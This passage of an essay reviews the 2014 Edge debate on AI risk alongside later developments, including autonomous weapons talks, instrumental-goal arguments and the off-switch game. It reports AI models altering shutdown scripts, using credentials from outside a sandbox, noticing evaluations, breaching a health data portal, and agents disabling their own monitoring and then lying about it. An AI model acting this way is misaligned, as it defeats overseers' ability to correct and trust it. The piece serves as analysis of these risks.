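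Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one, are a practical test of Lanier's advice. Both sides in Ukraine have used cheap drones in enormous numbers. A pilot steers most of them, often over a radio link that the enemy can jam. Some newer models get around the jamming by locking on to a target and flying the last stretch on their own. This software makes the weapon harder to stop, even if the motors and explosives stay the same. Software that needs no pilot at all would also let a small group use far more drones at once.

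Software also matters in choosing targets. Bender cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argues that people confuse two kinds of accuracy in algorithmic warfare. A weapon may reliably hit the person it is aimed at even when that person is the wrong target. This problem doesn't arise in Lanier's thought experiment, because his drones kill people at random.

In 2026 governments came close to starting negotiations on a treaty on these weapons, but they didn't agree to begin. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans from October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the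 main committees, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end.

On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The next day Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps toward a ban.

They met from November 16 to 20. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. The 128 member states couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

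The diplomats are trying to regulate autonomy, which Lanier called "totally misdirected". They have a good reason, because banning the actuators would mean banning drones, which armies and farmers both want. But Lanier was right that the political problem would be hard, and a treaty among governments wouldn't do much about the teenagers in his example.

### Later critics of AI as a myth

In his 2014 reply, Kelly counted Lanier among the people raising an alarm about AI. Three years later, Kelly made Lanier's comparison with religion himself, calling superhuman AI "a religious idea" and likening it to the cargo cults of Micronesia, where islanders who had seen wartime planes drop supplies prayed for the planes to come back.

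Kelly argues for the comparison with religion better than Lanier does. He first argues that the fear of a takeover depends on five assumptions without evidence: that AI is improving exponentially, that it will become general-purpose, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence has no limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most problems. He then calls the belief a myth. He thinks "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions, as the different talents of squirrels and people show.

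The fear doesn't depend on all five assumptions, however. A machine with limited intelligence could be dangerous, even if it didn't beat people at everything, if it were much better than them at planning, persuasion and engineering. Kelly's claim that a general-purpose system can't outperform specialized ones also looks weaker now, since general language models have replaced many specialized programs. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, put the chance of a superhuman AI above zero, and supported work on giving machines human values.

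Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a narrower target. Larson, a computer scientist, argues that nobody is entitled to call human-level AI inevitable, though he doesn't say it is impossible. In his view, programs can follow rules and generalize from data, but nobody knows how to program the kind of guess a detective uses to reach an explanation. This is a book-length version of Lanier's point about unknown distance, and it is still a fair objection to the word "inevitable". Larson also claims that the path to human-level AI "exists only in our imaginations", which is much harder to defend now that AI systems find new mathematical proofs.

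Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than any of these critics in *The AI Con* (2025). Lanier admires the techniques and objects to the story around them, while Bender and Hanna think the products often don't do what their sellers promise. Bender quotes the book's line that "AI is always people" and gives the example of Amazon's checkout-free shops, where workers in India handled a supposedly automatic payment system. The example shows that a claim about automation was false, but the line applies less well to language models, which depend on human writing and ratings but produce answers without a person writing each one.

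Leo XIV comes closest to the question that opened Lanier's talk, whether an algorithm is a person if a corporation is. In his October speech, the pope said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, so that people who were harmed would face "a faceless entity". If a company's AI system were a legal person with no money, someone it injured could sue it, win, and collect nothing, while the company kept its profits. A legislature could require insurance, but it could also just hold the company liable.

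The idea has had some official support. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it. Albania's prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender objects that if those decisions require judgment, the people elected to make them are avoiding their duty.

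Unlike Lanier, Leo XIV doesn't dismiss the worry about superintelligence. In the same speech he said that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people can't foresee or control. Marcus (2026) writes in *Report from the Vatican* that Russell and Tegmark, two of the four scientists behind the warning of May 2014, spoke at a private meeting there earlier that day.

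## What the respondents said about dangerous machines

Smolin and Kelly doubted that very capable machines were coming soon. Pinker doubted that such machines would want to harm anyone, and Kelly added that people could always fix them. Russell thought the danger was real and that his own field should work on it.

### How soon

Smolin was puzzled by the people who worried, because "all they seem to offer is a prediction based on Moore's law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kelly reports in The Technium that he asked AI researchers whether their systems were improving exponentially. They could point to exponential growth in inputs such as processors and training data, but not in the resulting intelligence. Nobody had a way to measure intelligence, and on narrow tests such as speech recognition, error rates were levelling off near zero.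 He concluded that people had decades to prepare.

Scores that level off can hide rapid progress, though. If a speech recognizer halves its error rate every year, from 16 percent to 8, 4 and 2, its accuracy rises from 84 percent to 92, 96 and 98, so each year's gain looks smaller than the last.

Researchers have since developed a partial substitute for the missing measure of intelligence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is exponential growth in output, at least for software. METR's metric doesn't measure intelligence in general, so Kelly was right about that, but his timescale of decades now looks doubtful.

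Brooks expected a much longer wait. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), posted on Robohub three days before Edge published Lanier's talk, he put malevolent AI centuries away. He thought that thirty years of work would, with spectacular luck, produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". He pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for more than a hundred years before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped, but the engineers first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. He also noted that the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, has no idea that people or houses exist.

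Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and tended to guess a date 15 to 25 years ahead. He took this to mean that nobody knows when it will arrive. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied in a comment that in that case nobody should be confident that it is far off either. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes the comment and adds that someone in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that people would soon fly, but had no grounds for saying that flight was centuries away.

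Luke Muehlhauser, answering Smolin for MIRI, denied that the case for worrying had ever depended on exponential growth. He cited a survey that asked the most cited living AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2070 for a 90 percent chance. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected it to take longer, but they wanted people to start preparing early because they thought making such a machine safe would take decades. In its reply to Brooks, MIRI argued similarly that it is little comfort if human-level AI is 200 years away but a safe version is 250 years away.

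In late 2026 AI still can't do most professions as well as a typical worker, partly because so many jobs involve manual work. The survey gave this a 10 percent chance of happening by 2024, so it was likely that the date would pass without it. But many forecasts now give earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil, whom Patel counts among those expecting a longer wait, said in a debate that November that his median date for full automation was 2040. If either is right, Muehlhauser, Bostrom and the researchers in the survey were all too cautious.

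Brooks wrote that deep learning couldn't tell a machine what makes cats more like dogs than like salamanders, but chatbots can now explain this. His doubts about robots have held up better. Robohub noted in November 2026 that a new AI100 report still listed embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) as an open grand challenge.

### What a machine would want

Pinker wrote that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He saw intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, not as the source of the goal. Despots and serial killers exist, he argued, because natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species. He suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems with no wish to dominate anyone.

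Muehlhauser agreed that a machine could be very intelligent and have almost any goal. Like Bostrom, he worried about the means it would use to achieve that goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has a reason to acquire more computers and improve its own design, because both would help it produce more digits. It also has a reason to stop people who might switch it off or take the computers back. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals, because the machine pursues them only as a means to another goal. A machine that calculates pi and one that makes paperclips have completely different final goals, but both need electricity and both fail if someone unplugs them.

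The same reasoning applies to changes in the machine's goal. If engineers offered to rewrite the pi machine so that it grew tomatoes, it would refuse because this would produce fewer digits of pi. Muehlhauser allowed one exception, for a machine that trusts someone else to make the change better than it could, but he didn't expect a superintelligence to trust people that way.

Pinker's point about psychology is correct, but it answers a different worry. This mix-up was common. Muehlhauser (2015) attached the label "malevolence confusion" to six entries in his list *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*.

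Muehlhauser claimed too much when he wrote that taking over the world is a good idea for almost any goal a superhuman AI could have. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have played better with more processors, but it never tried to get them, because it could choose only among chess moves. The argument applies only to a machine that can take many kinds of action, plan far ahead and pursue results beyond its current task. The machine must also be strong enough that a takeover would be less risky than cooperation.

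One of Bostrom's own examples shows the difference. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* retells his story of a machine that turns the Solar System into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026 without any such disaster. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who was describing a far more powerful machine with a single fixed goal, but it shows that a hard goal alone isn't enough to produce that outcome.

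Experiments on current models give his side limited support. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, altered the shutdown program so that they could carry on, and a few did so even when told to allow the shutdown.

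In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause and found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the math. So the experiment is poor evidence that these models want to survive. Muehlhauser's argument doesn't depend on their wanting to, since a machine can block a shutdown just to finish its work, but here clearer instructions were enough to prevent this.

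Pinker later answered the argument about means more directly in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), his reply to that year's Edge annual question. He wrote that engineers would build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters, and that progress was so slow that they would have plenty of time to learn from each version.

Pinker goes further in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he calls stories about a misunderstood goal "self-refuting". He argues that they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant.

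The second half of this argument is weak, because a machine can know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. An accountant who finds a loophole in the tax code usually knows what the legislators wanted. The first half is better, since developers do test their models. But a test is informative only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, as a table saw does. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

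### Fixing it afterwards

Kelly thought the problem was an ordinary engineering problem. If an AI made decisions that people disliked, they would change its algorithms, just as they correct their own mistakes. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted.

Muehlhauser answered with the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated system lost about $440 million in 45 minutes one morning in August 2012. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code there began sending out orders by mistake. While trying to stop it, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made those malfunction too.

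Kelly's argument is about correction, so the Knight case is relevant to it, though he could fairly object that the software was a crude program and not AI. Knight did correct its software, but too late to save the money, and its first attempt made the losses worse.

People also have to know when something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

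Some evidence supports Kelly too. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and tested its models in it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.2. This is roughly what Kelly predicted, since a developer saw behavior it disliked and a later model showed much less of it. However, Mythos 5.2 also produced text saying it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

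Kelly considered it very unlikely that an AI would make itself impossible for people to reprogram. He couldn't see what the AI would gain, and thought it might just as easily let anyone change it. But he added that people can't easily rewrite their own minds either, that there was probably an evolutionary reason for this, and that AIs "may need the same self-protection". This comes close to conceding Muehlhauser's point about goals.

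A milder version of the lockout has already happened. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent about their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. No agent made itself unalterable in either case, and OpenAI found out about both.

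Kelly's last argument is that teaching machines ethics is an opportunity for people. A driverless car needs an explicit rule about whom to hit when it can't avoid everyone, and writing one would force people to make their own morality more consistent. He says that machines without such teaching "would be scary, even with minimal levels of smartness". He therefore wants much the same work done as Russell does, and objects mainly to doing it out of fear. He also directs that objection at Lanier, but he misreads him, since Lanier had called the fear silly.

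### Russell on myths and moonshine

Russell called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine", after a remark by the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on September 11, 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was talking "the merest moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the idea that makes something possible can come hours after an expert calls it impossible, rather than centuries later, as Brooks suggested.

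Russell's story about Szilard is a good warning against confident dismissals, but it compares the time it takes to have an idea with the time it takes to build something, which is what Brooks was talking about. Szilard had his idea within a day, but a working reactor took until December 1942. Russell also chose a case where the expert was wrong, and he could have chosen one where the optimists were wrong, such as fusion power. He didn't claim that the story proved anything. He thought a convincing argument that the risk was more than tiny was enough.

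Russell borrowed the phrase "miracle of understanding" from Nathan Myhrvold. At a GeekWire event in 2025, Myhrvold said AI couldn't yet create a new abstract concept and reason about it, and that at different times he had thought three to five miracles were needed. AI systems have since settled several famous open problems in mathematics. That must have taken some new ideas, though a proof doesn't have to contain a new concept of the kind Myhrvold meant.

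Russell agreed with the sceptics that many arguments for worrying were bad, including crude uses of Moore's law and stories of machines that become conscious and turn evil. His own argument is about machines that make good decisions, meaning decisions that score well on whatever objective a designer has written down. He sees two problems. The objective may not match what people value, because those values are hard to specify. And any sufficiently capable system will act to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

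He then makes the mathematical point that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extremes, and these may include things people care about.

Suppose a factory manager has 10 units of money to divide between output and safety. If the objective is output alone, every unit spent on safety lowers the score, so an optimizer spends all 10 on output. This doesn't require any hostility toward the workers, because they aren't part of the objective. People might have preferred to spend 7 on output and 3 on safety, but the objective doesn't include that preference.

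This doesn't always follow, and Russell says only that it will "often" happen. Some safety may increase output. If 2 units of safety prevent breakdowns that would reduce output by 3, the optimizer allocates those 2 units, because an output of 8 is better than 7, but it allocates no more than output requires. With a rule that at least 3 units must go to safety, it allocates exactly 3. An optimizer that stops at an output of 6 leaves 4 units free. And if safety used no resources, cutting it would not increase output. The argument applies when the things people care about compete for resources with the objective, nobody has written in a limit, and the system maximizes the objective.

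Russell argued that AI researchers should change their aim to building systems whose goals provably match human values, and should treat this as part of AI, just as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of fusion. This problem is now usually called value alignment. He thought researchers would have to solve it even for fairly simple machines that work among people. Proving that a system's goals match human values would be difficult because it would require a mathematical definition of those values, and people disagree about what they are.

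### McCorduck, and the missing economics

McCorduck took a middle position. She wrote that machines were getting smarter because people were working hard to make them so, and that the benefits and the perils were equally real. She thought philosophers, lawyers and many others would slowly work out what a machine should do when it looks after a frail old person, or whom it should kill on a battlefield, and that their answers would be open to revision. She noted that the main American association of AI researchers had been holding panels on such questions for five years.

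Muehlhauser said he agreed most with this paragraph, but it covers only half of Russell's problem. Even if an ethics panel can decide what a machine should do, engineers still have to get the machine to do it. A slow inquiry also works only if the machines improve slowly.

Utopia or Dystopia, a blog, discussed Lanier's economic argument about two weeks after Edge published the talk. Neither Kelly nor Russell addresses it. The blog agreed that companies had used human intelligence without accounting for it and sold it back as AI. On this view, people who respond to automation by making workers cheaper, for instance by scrapping the minimum wage, wrongly assume that human intelligence is becoming superfluous.

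But the same post predicts that machines will be able to do perhaps most human jobs within about fifty years. If that happens, much human work will be superfluous, whoever supplied the examples. The post makes a better point about politics. It predicts that AI will help turn societies into oligarchies, and argues that to deal with truly intelligent machines later, people must first make sure today's machines serve everyone. This connects Lanier's two claims in a way he didn't.

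### From the Edge debate to a research field

In January 2015 nearly 200 people, including several of Lanier's respondents, answered Edge's annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?" MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* collects excerpts from the answers. Brooks warned against mistaking performance for competence, since a program may correctly label a photograph of a baby with a stuffed toy but lack most of the knowledge of a person who could do the same. Krause called the idea of one giant machine overtaking people laughable and worried more about insurers, drug companies and armies using AI. Mullainathan, writing with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, said people should first worry about giving machines decisions they aren't intelligent enough to make. Krause's and Mullainathan's answers are closer to Lanier's concerns than to Bostrom's.

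Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, expected the argument to become irrelevant. He wrote that exponential growth seems sudden when people finally notice it, and that it usually starts to slow down around then, as the extreme hopes and fears fade. Eleven years later, growth in AI has not slowed and those hopes and fears have not faded.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Russell and many other prominent researchers signed it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute as grants. MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year at the time.

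The Edge debate had some influence, though hardly the kind its sceptics wanted. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding whether to fund work on AI risk, treated the conversation as broadly representative of the case against worrying, and found such discussions unconvincing. It was less careful with the open letter, which it took as a reason for concern under either of two opposite readings, even though that makes the letter weak evidence. If the signatories really were worried about losing control of AI, that was concerning. If they had signed without thinking about the question, that was concerning too, because it would mean that the people best placed to examine the risk weren't doing so.

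Russell spent the following years looking for a way to avoid the problem of imperfect objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), written for general readers, he proposed that a machine should be unsure what people want and should learn it from what they do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2017) works out one consequence of this approach.

Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 units of value and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 minus 4, or 2. If it waits for her decision, and she knows whether the plan is good, she will allow a good plan and switch the robot off before a bad one, so the expected value is 6. The robot therefore does better by not disabling its off switch, even without being told to leave it alone.

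The result depends on the robot's uncertainty about its plan and on the owner's judgment. If she makes the wrong choice more than 40 percent of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. If the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting. A machine that has learned a great deal about people, or wrongly thinks it has, may therefore lose its reason to let them switch it off.

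In his 2014 reply Russell also said that nobody in the field was calling for basic research to be regulated, which he thought neither feasible nor sensible. By March 2023 he was willing to slow the work down. Skeptic lists him and George Dyson, another of Lanier's respondents, among the signatories of an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the laboratories wouldn't agree to it quickly.
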